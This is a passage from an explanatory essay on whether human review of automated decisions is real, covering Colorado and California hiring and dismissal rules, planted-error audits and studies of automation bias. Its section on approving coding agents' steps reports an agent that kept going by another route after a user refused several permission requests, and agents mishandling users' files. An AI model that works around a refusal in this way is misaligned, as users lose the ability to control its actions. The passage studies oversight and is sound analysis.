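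Under the adopted rules, as Staney reports them, the employer has 30 days after a rejection to explain what part the software played. It then has 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the applicant asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review, so the employer could not use one program to summarise the application and another to draft the reviewer's reasons.

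The employer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* promised a list of factors for judging what is reasonable. The exception should be fairly narrow for a large employer. If 5% of the chain's 9,500 rejected applicants asked for a review, spending five minutes on each application would take about 40 hours, and a supermarket chain would struggle to argue that this is commercially unreasonable.

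Employers must also keep records for three years to show compliance. The statute's examples are version identifiers, change logs and documents about changes made to reduce risk, all of which concern the software. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed by graduate student Kerry Thornhill in October 2026, asked the state to require records of what human reviewers considered. Such records would help applicants as well as inspectors, since applicants need to know the grounds for a rejection before they can dispute them.

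### Who will check in Colorado?

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. A rejected applicant cannot sue under the law but keeps existing rights, such as those under Colorado's discrimination law. If the attorney general thinks an employer can fix a violation, the employer gets a notice and 60 days to do so. The attorney general does not have to offer this chance to an employer that violated the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the provision expires in 2030.

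The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law takes effect halfway through that year, so the annual cost may be higher, but a staff of that size could examine very few employers' reviews. From 2028, the attorney general must report each January how many actions the office has filed and how many cure periods it has offered.

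A court order may delay even that. In April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's earlier AI law, which the legislature passed in 2024 and replaced with Senate Bill 26-189. Enforcement of the earlier law stopped on 27 April. KPA, a workplace compliance company, says a federal court issued a temporary restraining order, while Tech Jacks Solutions says the attorney general agreed to a stay. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, still described enforcement as suspended in October. On 3 December, Staney wrote that enforcement would stay on hold until two weeks after the judge's ruling, and that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. KPA, however, thinks the replacement law removed the lawsuit's immediate practical effect, so employers cannot be sure that the order protects them under the new law.

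In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the start date of 1 January 2027 was too soon. The state had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted, but it had not defined that phrase, bound itself to the promise, or estimated what the rules would cost. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first duties, a grace period, or staged deadlines that began with the most important duties, such as human review. It also asked the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute.

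The complaint about timing is reasonable, because employers had six weeks between the adoption of the rules and the start date, and an employer that has never recorded how its managers decide cannot create those records afterwards. The complaint is a weaker objection to the presumption itself, since only the employer has the evidence.

EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, pressed for stronger rules in joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. One of EPIC's lawyers also testified at the state's public hearing on 26 October.

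### Corroborating a dismissal

California has taken a different approach for existing employees. SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, requires a human to corroborate some disciplinary and dismissal decisions that employers make with automated systems.

Corroborating a finding ordinarily means supporting it with evidence from another source. Suppose software at one of the chain's stores flags a cashier for theft because the cashier processes an unusual number of refunds. A manager who rereads the software's report and finds it convincing has not corroborated it. Running a second program on the same till records adds little, because any error in the records will affect both programs. The manager would have to check other sources, for instance by watching the store's camera footage, matching refunds to returned goods, or asking the cashier. An earlier bill, which the governor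 vetoed in 2025, gave examples of other evidence a reviewer might gather, including supervisors' evaluations, personnel files and interviews with witnesses.

It is easier to check whether the evidence supports a dismissal than whether the manager thought hard enough. Camera footage and stock records exist independently of the manager's account, so an inspector or a court can examine them and decide whether they justify the dismissal.

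Looking for corroboration can also bias the search. A manager who needs support for a dismissal may stop at the first late arrival in the personnel file, although lateness has nothing to do with theft. The cashier may work at the returns desk, which would explain the refunds, but a manager looking for confirmation has little reason to check the rota. A better review would also look for evidence that the software is wrong.

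The method also works better for dismissals than for hiring. An employer has months or years of evidence about a cashier, but may know nothing about an applicant beyond the application the software has already scored.

### Why override rates prove little

Regulators could count how often reviewers disagree with the software instead of judging individual reviews. Colorado's rules already accept a decision that goes against the software's output as evidence of independence. A reviewer who has never disagreed in thousands of cases looks suspicious, but disagreement is much weaker evidence that a review was real.

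Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. A careful reviewer overrides 40 decisions, all of them wrong. A careless reviewer also overrides 40, but picks them at random. Since 5% of all the decisions are wrong, about two of those 40 overrides will catch an error. The other 38 or so will overturn correct decisions, creating new errors if each decision is yes or no.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
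|---|---|---|
| Decisions overridden | 40 | 40 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Software errors caught | 40 of 50 | About 2 of 50 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 0 | About 38 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 10 | About 86 |

The two reviewers override the software at the same rate, but one removes most of the errors, while the other leaves more errors than the 50 the software would have made alone.

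The override rate also depends on how often the software is wrong. If the vendor improves the software so that it makes only five errors in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who still catches 80% of them will override four. The override rate falls from 4% to 0.4%, although the reviewer is as careful as before. A regulator who set a minimum of 2% would penalise this reviewer, or teach them to overturn 16 correct decisions to meet it.

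An employer that wanted evidence of human review for Colorado could do something similar by telling recruiters to overrule the screen occasionally, preferably for applicants who scored 59 and whom the store needed anyway. The record would then show real overrides, even though none of them resulted from a review.

### How to test the reviewer

Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to replace the claim that a human is in the loop with explicit tests of the reviewer's power to judge. They suggest measuring how many planted errors reviewers detect and how long they spend on each case, and checking afterwards whether reviewers could change outcomes. Their article is a perspective piece with no data on how well these measures work, but the examples of the two reviewers above show what each measure could add.

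A planted error is a case in which the tester knows that the software's output is wrong. An auditor might put 20 applications from obviously suitable candidates into the recruiter's queue with scores in the 30s. The careful reviewer, who catches 80% of errors, should catch about 16. The careless one, who overrides 4% of cases at random, should catch about one. A pass mark of ten would almost always separate them. Airports test their screeners the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage.

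A company can defeat this test by planting errors that nobody could miss, such as a score of zero for a surgeon applying for a surgical post, or by warning staff when a test is coming. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fake applications on their own, perhaps because they all arrive on a Monday. An outside auditor who bases the planted cases on the software's past mistakes would make cheating harder, but could still plant only the kinds of error that somebody has noticed before.

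Review times are easier to collect, but they are better evidence of a bad review than of a good one. A recruiter who spends 20 seconds on a four-page application has not read it, but one who spends five minutes may have been doing something else. A company can inflate the times by telling staff to leave applications open, or by having the software disable the "confirm" button for a few minutes. Staffing is harder to fake. Reviewing 1,000 cases for five minutes each takes 83 hours, so an inspector can compare the claimed times with the rota. The inspector can also check whether reviewers spend longer on difficult cases, because a fixed delay produces much the same time for easy and difficult ones.

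In a sampled check, a second qualified person decides some of the same cases without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision. The auditor can start with each reviewer's 40 overrides. All 40 of the careful reviewer's will prove correct, but only about two of the careless one's will. Checking overrides takes little time, but it reveals nothing about a reviewer who never overrides, so the auditor must also sample approvals. Each reviewer approved 960 decisions, including 10 errors for the careful reviewer and 48 for the careless one. A random sample of 200 approvals from each would contain about two errors from the careful reviewer and ten from the careless one. A sample of 20 would contain an average of 0.2 and one, too few to tell the reviewers apart.

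A company can spoil this check by choosing the sample itself, or by letting the second reviewer see what the first decided. The check also depends on people agreeing on what counts as an error. They will usually agree on whether an applicant has a driving licence, but if two experienced recruiters disagree about whether somebody would make a good cashier, that does not show that either was careless. Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester decides the right answer in advance, but for the same reason they are of little use for testing how reviewers handle borderline cases.

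Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest that reviewers justify decisions in their own words. This would once have taken more effort than a click, but a recruiter can now have a chatbot write a plausible paragraph for every rejection. The paragraph is therefore weak evidence of a real review unless somebody can question the recruiter about it.

The tests work better together, since a company that inflates its review times will still fail the test that uses planted errors. But in the hiring example from Colorado's rules, the employer rebuts the presumption with evidence that the manager did a review, and does not have to show how many mistakes the manager would have caught.

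### Could a promise to pay prove that the review is real?

If records are easy to fake, a promise to pay might be more convincing evidence of real review. A company that keeps capable reviewers should be more willing to promise a large payment if its review fails than a company that only pretends to keep them. Bauer models such promises mathematically in the September 2026 paper *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, and asks how large a promise courts will enforce. The "penalty" in the model is a sum that a provider promises its client by contract. The model does not cover regulators' fines.

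Suppose the screen's vendor tells the supermarket chain that trained people check its results, and a failure would cost the chain £100,000. If the chain could prove such a failure 85% of the time, the vendor would have to promise to pay about £118,000 (£100,000 divided by 0.85) for each proven failure for the chain to recover its loss on average. Proof becomes harder if the AI that checks the results is built on the same model as the AI that produced them, because both tend to make the same mistakes. If that reduced the chance of proof to 60%, the payment would have to rise to about £167,000. The vendor must also be able to pay, and a court must be willing to enforce the promise.

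The last condition is difficult because courts in many countries restrict contractual penalties. Since a UK Supreme Court decision in 2015, English courts have refused to enforce such a payment only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer supposes that keeping capable human reviewers available could be such an interest, and makes three main assumptions:

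- Contracts promise the largest multiple of the loss that courts might ever enforce. A court that recognises the interest enforces the promise in full, and any other court awards only the actual loss.
- A court recognises the interest only if promises of that kind would really distinguish capable providers from the rest, given what people expect courts to enforce.
- Cases differ in how large a multiple they need.

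The second assumption makes the argument circular. Large promises reveal who has real reviewers only if people expect courts to enforce them, and courts enforce them only if they reveal it. Bauer expresses this as

*m′ = 1 + λF(m)*

where *m* is the multiple of the loss that people now expect courts to enforce, and *m′* is the average multiple that courts then enforce. *F(m)* is the share of cases in which *m* is large enough to distinguish capable providers, and *λ* is how far above the actual loss a court will go when it recognises the interest.

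For England, Bauer sets *λ* at 3, so the largest enforceable promise is four times the loss. If people expect a multiple of 2, the model gives an average of 2.38. Expectations then rise, more promises become informative, and this continues until they reach 4. If people expect 1.5, hardly any promises are informative, so courts award little more than the loss and expectations fall to 1. The dividing line is 1.77, so two countries with the same law and technology could end up with different results if people's expectations started on different sides of it.

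If a provider promises damages equal only to the client's loss (a multiple of 1), the promise cannot distinguish capable providers from others unless clients can prove every failure. Bauer says this limit always applies in the United States, because American contract law restricts agreed damages to compensation. On this model, a vendor in Colorado or California could not use such a promise to prove that its reviewers are real.

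English expectations also start to fall if insurers stop covering AI failures and providers cannot pay 1.77 times the loss. In Bauer's example, expectations recover if the insurance returns after one period. After three periods without it, the multiple drops below the dividing line and keeps falling to 1 even if the insurance returns. When Bauer adds random shocks to the model, recovery from the low level becomes possible but usually takes an extremely long time.

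A computer has checked the model's core proofs, so those results follow from the assumptions, but the check does not show that courts behave as Bauer assumes. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised maintaining professional capability as a legitimate interest, and chose the model's main values from legal sources and an earlier paper instead of estimating them from data.

Companies may also be able to avoid the problem, because the restriction on penalties applies to payments for breaking a contract, not to the contract's basic price. Bauer argues that, at worst, companies have to do the work of drafting around the restriction. The supermarket chain could, for example, pay the vendor a higher fee for each month in which the vendor's reviewers catch 80% of planted errors.

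Either kind of contract protects the chain but not its applicants. The promise to pay also depends on someone proving the failure, which is unlikely when the screen rejects a good applicant who then goes to work elsewhere. If the chain could prove one such mistake in 20, the vendor would have to promise 20 times the loss, but Bauer's English courts would enforce at most four times the loss.

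## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Researchers have tested whether doctors, benefits advisers and programmers catch a system's mistakes, though nobody has tested the supermarket recruiter by planting errors in the queue. In most of these experiments, people corrected some of the system's mistakes but accepted many that they would probably have avoided without it.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial in which 48 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The physicians were told that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its advice to be right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last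 ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The recordings had not become harder. Half the physicians classified each sound before they saw the advice, and these unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout. From the second block onwards, the answers physicians gave after seeing the advice were more accurate than the system's but less accurate than the unaided ones. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians reported that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

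In the last block, where the system was wrong every time, the physicians rejected more than half of its answers but still accepted about four in ten.

The trial also tested a popular remedy, making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had found in 2021 that such measures reduced over-reliance on AI advice, but in the heart-sound trial they brought no overall improvement. In the last block, physicians who saw the advice first got 65% of their answers right. Those who judged first ended up with 52%, and some of them had evidently given up correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians who disagreed with a supposedly 96% accurate system doubted themselves, because their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. With only 24 people in each group, the gap is weak evidence that judging first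 does harm, but better evidence that it does not protect people who can still change their answer.

### Why people miss errors

Researchers studying pilots distinguished two kinds of mistake that automation bias produces. In an error of *commission*, a person follows wrong advice, as when the recruiter rejects the applicant who scored 57 even though the application shows that they would do the job well. In an error of *omission*, a person misses a problem, such as a forged reference on an application that scored 85, because the system did not flag it. Requiring someone to review every warning does not prevent errors of omission, because they occur when there is no warning.

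Expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong.

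People also become worse at finding errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that simulated baggage screening in a laboratory, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. A vendor that makes its screening tool more accurate may therefore make the recruiter less likely to notice each remaining mistake. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found a similar effect among recruiters and called it "falling asleep at the wheel". *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters at the job site Jobindex, reports that the more experienced recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when given higher-quality AI.

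Over months or years, reviewers can lose the skill they need to disagree with the system. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible case from four Polish endoscopy centres. Doctors there found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI system that points out growths in the bowel. Afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies they performed without AI was 22%. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

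Heavy workloads make this worse, because someone with hundreds of cases to clear needs shortcuts, and agreeing with the system is the easiest one. Mitchell and colleagues explain that people are also more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it is the reason for asking reviewers to judge first.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

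A reviewer can also fail by overturning a correct output. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in a trial with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw suggestions that supposedly came from a chatbot. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance and varied their accuracy between caseworkers, from 53% to 100%.

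Caseworkers got 49% of the questions right without suggestions and averaged 76% with suggestions from the best chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate. But on easy questions, 75% of caseworkers without suggestions answered correctly, compared with only 30% of those who saw a wrong suggestion. That comparison is based on four questions, though wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on medium and hard ones.

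The caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%, when following it every time would have given them 100%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". The caseworkers could not tell good advice from bad, so the problem was not simply too much or too little trust. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it actually was was only 0.04. They reported following its advice about 70% of the time, with no significant difference between those with good and bad chatbots.

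Whether review improves on a system's own decisions depends on both failures and on how good the system is. For yes-or-no decisions, suppose the system is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct outputs. Accuracy after review is then

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review helps only if it removes more errors, (1 − *a*)*c*, than it adds, *aw*. The table shows that when a system is accurate, a reviewer who catches half of its errors can wrongly change only a small share of its correct outputs before review stops helping.

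| System's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors the reviewer corrects | Correct outputs the reviewer can overturn before review does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 200 | 200 of 600 (33%) |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

The heart-sound physicians exceeded this limit in the first block, where the system was right for 90% of recordings. They scored 81%, but would have scored 90% by always following the system. They must have rejected about 10% of its correct answers even if they caught none of its errors, and about 21% if they caught all of them.

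These averages weight all errors equally, but the people affected may consider some errors worse than others. A reviewer who stops five wrongful dismissals but also keeps ten poor performers lowers accuracy, though many people would still want that reviewer.

### Reviewers with preferences of their own

Lawmakers often hope that a human will notice when software discriminates. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people, who chose candidates to interview for jobs in 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. The researchers signalled race through names and membership of student and cultural associations, and closely matched the qualifications of the candidates they compared.

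Without AI advice, or with advice that favoured nobody, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Whether the bias matched common stereotypes or reversed them made little difference. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were still influenced by them in some conditions. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype.

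The candidates were about equally good, so no single recommendation looked like a mistake. The bias was visible only as a pattern across many choices, and each participant saw just four rounds. A recruiter who reviews applications one at a time is in much the same position, so the result is stronger evidence of the limits of case-by-case review than of carelessness by the participants.

An experiment by the European Commission's research centre had a very different result. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a timed arithmetic test or decided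 how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how the people they chose had performed.

About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which one they had, and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Professionals with the generic AI were no less likely to follow it than those with the fair AI were to follow theirs.

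The professionals did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, they chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its ratings. Yet the AIs still changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, because the professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much as when they worked alone.

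Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their participants as averse to algorithms, while participants in the résumé experiment copied the AI. Differences in design may explain much of this contrast. The résumés were closely matched, so participants had little reason to depart from the AI. The professionals in the European experiment saw applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score, and had just written down which of these they cared about. In both experiments, a biased system led to biased decisions. The European one also shows that a company can remove gender and nationality from its software and still discriminate through its reviewers. In interviews afterwards, the professionals said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

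### Approving an agent's next step

Programmers who use AI agents may answer hundreds of permission requests in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't show how often users miss dangerous ones. According to the software company Hyrax, which summarised Anthropic's results, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a test, or 14%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. An AI classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline.

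Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was using these results to justify replacing human approval with its own classifier. But the decline within a session fits what others have found. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still keeping to the limit, and people have less reason to refuse if refusing may not work.

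Approval requests can also leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to act without asking, often to escape the constant prompts. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. Some users who approved a harmful action therefore had no practical way of recognising it. The reports cover only failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how often review works.

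Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests with little scrutiny. Users may also reject plans more often because plans need more changes. Reading a plan has its own risk, because the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced programmers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do.

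Many users stop reviewing each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on Anthropic's usage data, says that new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. A user who then watches the agent and interrupts it has moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

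### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software checked each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay, and flagged mismatches. Cigna's doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Internal documents showed that they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

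One Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor told reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Rejecting 121,000 claims would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but over 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, at five minutes each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" to describe the system as letting doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. The former executive who developed the system said it identified claims Cigna was entitled to reject, and that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

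The documents do not show how many of the rejections were wrong. One rejected claim came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Few patients go that far, and Cigna estimated that 5% would appeal. Two members later sued the company in California. According to The Hospitalist, they alleged that it had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

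Former employees said that Cigna's doctors did not see the patients' records at all, so automation bias does not explain this case. The heart-sound physicians, by contrast, heard every recording and were still misled. Training Cigna's doctors to resist the software would have made no difference, because the company would first have had to give them the records and far more time.

### What trained staff do at work

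Much of the earlier evidence came from experiments with members of the public. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. Workers who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. They could not judge how accurate the score was, and it raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. In the 2022 survey of oversight policies, Green concluded that the vast majority of research showed people could not reliably do what the policies required.

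Studies of professionals at work give a more mixed picture. In 2019 Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray reported on London police trials of live facial recognition. Across six trials, the software produced 42 matches that they could analyse. Officers rejected 16 and judged 26 credible. They lost sight of four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, only eight of whom were the person on the watchlist. The officers caught some of the software's mistakes, but they still believed it far too often.

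Judges in Virginia departed from their risk scores much more freely. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but often gave young defendants shorter sentences than the scores implied. Using the scores produced no detectable gain in public safety and did not reduce imprisonment. Following them strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young defendants' sentences. A young defendant may well be more likely to reoffend but also less to blame, so a judge who seems to have misjudged the risk may instead be making a moral judgement.

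The best-known evidence in favour of reviewers comes from the child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault caused the tool to show staff the wrong risk score for some reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later calculated what the scores should have been. Staff took the scores into account, but they were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

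Unlike the participants in most experiments, the staff used the tool every day, knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's records. A score based on faulty data could therefore conflict with information in front of them. However, they still followed some of the wrong scores, and the study compared their decisions with a corrected score rather than with what later happened to the children.

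Reviewers in the same county also reduced a racial disparity. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found in 2022 that the software alone would have produced a 20% gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children, and that the staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9%. Human review can add bias, as in the European hiring experiment, or remove some of it.

These differences make it risky to apply a percentage from an experiment to a workplace. Some features of experiments probably make reviewers look worse than they are. In the heart-sound experiment, the physicians could not examine a patient, the researchers had told them that a failing system was 96% accurate, and 18 of the 48 were final-year medical students. The caseworkers could look things up at work but not in the experiment.

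Other features of these studies may make reviewers look better. Experimenters plant many errors to measure the results, and people find frequent errors more easily than rare ones. Participants work for an hour or so, without a manager's targets, and they usually know they are in a study. The supermarket recruiter has a harder job than most of these participants, with 20 seconds per application and a screen that may be wrong in only a few cases a day.

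Staff may also stop using a tool that the experiment required them to look at. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a report on the caseworker trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, notes that use of the chatbot in real work tended to decline over time.

### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do better than either when people outperformed the AI on their own, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. People who know a task well enough to beat the system are presumably also better at recognising when it is wrong.

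Explaining the system's output to reviewers has not reliably helped them catch its mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which advice from a systematically biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy to 62%. Adding explanations raised it to 64%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

Combining separate human and AI judgements has worked better. In 2025 Zöller and colleagues combined more than 40,000 physician diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with diagnoses from five AI models. The mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, groups of physicians, and the models alone. Physicians and models tended to make different mistakes, so one often had the right answer when the other missed it.

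The physicians in that study did not review each other's diagnoses or see the models', and a fixed formula combined the results. But in the heart-sound trial, the physicians who judged first then had to choose between their own answer and the machine's, and too often chose the machine's. The supermarket chain could keep the benefit of an independent judgement by having one recruiter judge a batch of applications without seeing the scores, and a colleague look at those where the recruiter's judgement differed from the screen's result. This would take far more than 20 seconds per application, so the chain might do it only for scores near the cut-off, such as the applicant's 57.

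## Can a late review supply moral judgement?

The physicians' questions about heart sounds and the caseworkers' questions had correct answers, but people often want a human reviewer to make moral judgements. Suppose the screen is right about the applicant with 57, who will leave the supermarket after eight months to care for a dying parent. A recruiter who looks for errors will find none, but an accurate prediction does not settle whether the chain ought to turn somebody away for that reason.

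Both kinds of question can arise in the same case. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment agency used to find fraud. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not monitor, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not reply. An audit found that the system was wrong 93% of the time, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the accusation. More careful reviewers might have lowered the 44% error rate. But a reviewer could also have asked whether an unanswered questionnaire is reason enough to take someone's wages, which would have been a fair question even if most of the accusations had been true.

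### What the recruiter would need

To judge whether a rejection is right, the recruiter needs the relevant details, such as why the applicant will leave. The recruiter also needs real alternatives, time to think about them, and the authority to refuse. The recruiter must also be ready to answer for the choice by giving the applicant reasons that were the recruiter's own.

A reviewer who comes late can still learn the particulars of a case, give reasons and have the authority to refuse. If the process allows only 20 seconds per application, however, a recruiter cannot read it, and so does not learn the particulars and has no reasons to give except the score. The recruiter may still have the authority to refuse, but has nothing to base a refusal on.

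A team of philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists has drawn up a similar list. According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a person who oversees an AI system is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- *Causal power*: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation and about what they could do.
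- *Self-control*: they can decide on a course of action and follow it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to do the job properly.

The first three conditions together make the person morally responsible, and the fourth makes a responsible person effective.

The recruiter has causal power if they can stop a rejection. If the software sends the rejection again the next night, the "stop" button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, which they distinguish from an option that is real but unattractive, such as one that obliges the recruiter to write an explanation. Epistemic access is weaker, since the recruiter sees the 57 but not what produced it. The recruiter may also lack self-control in the relevant sense, whether because they are drunk or exhausted or because the task is too dull for a normal person to keep their mind on. Confirming 9,500 rejections may be such a task.

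Fitting intentions are hard to secure in hiring. Sterz and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. If the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite people who look less suitable, the manager cannot do both. They note that the EU's AI Act contains little that requires fitting intentions, because the law regulates what people do more than what they intend.

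A recruiter who meets all four conditions can make a moral judgement, but might not. Meeting the conditions also does little to show whether the recruiter is the right person to make it.

### Tracking and tracing

Another approach is to look at the whole arrangement of people and machines. Diplomats and campaigners have called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what the phrase means, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may influence some parts of a process but not the parts that matter most morally, or may only press a button when a light comes on. *Meaningful human control* (2021) observes that the idea has since spread to other uses of AI that affect people's rights and safety. It can therefore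 be applied to hiring.

The first condition, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test, which comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is how the system would respond if those reasons or facts were different. One image classifier told wolves from huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. For the hiring screen, the test might be whether the score would change if the applicant planned to leave out of boredom rather than to care for a parent. If the score would be 57 either way, the screen does not track the applicant's reason for leaving.

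A recruiter could make up for this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system, so a recruiter who reads about the parent and responds to what they read makes the system more responsive than the software alone, while one who confirms everything does not.

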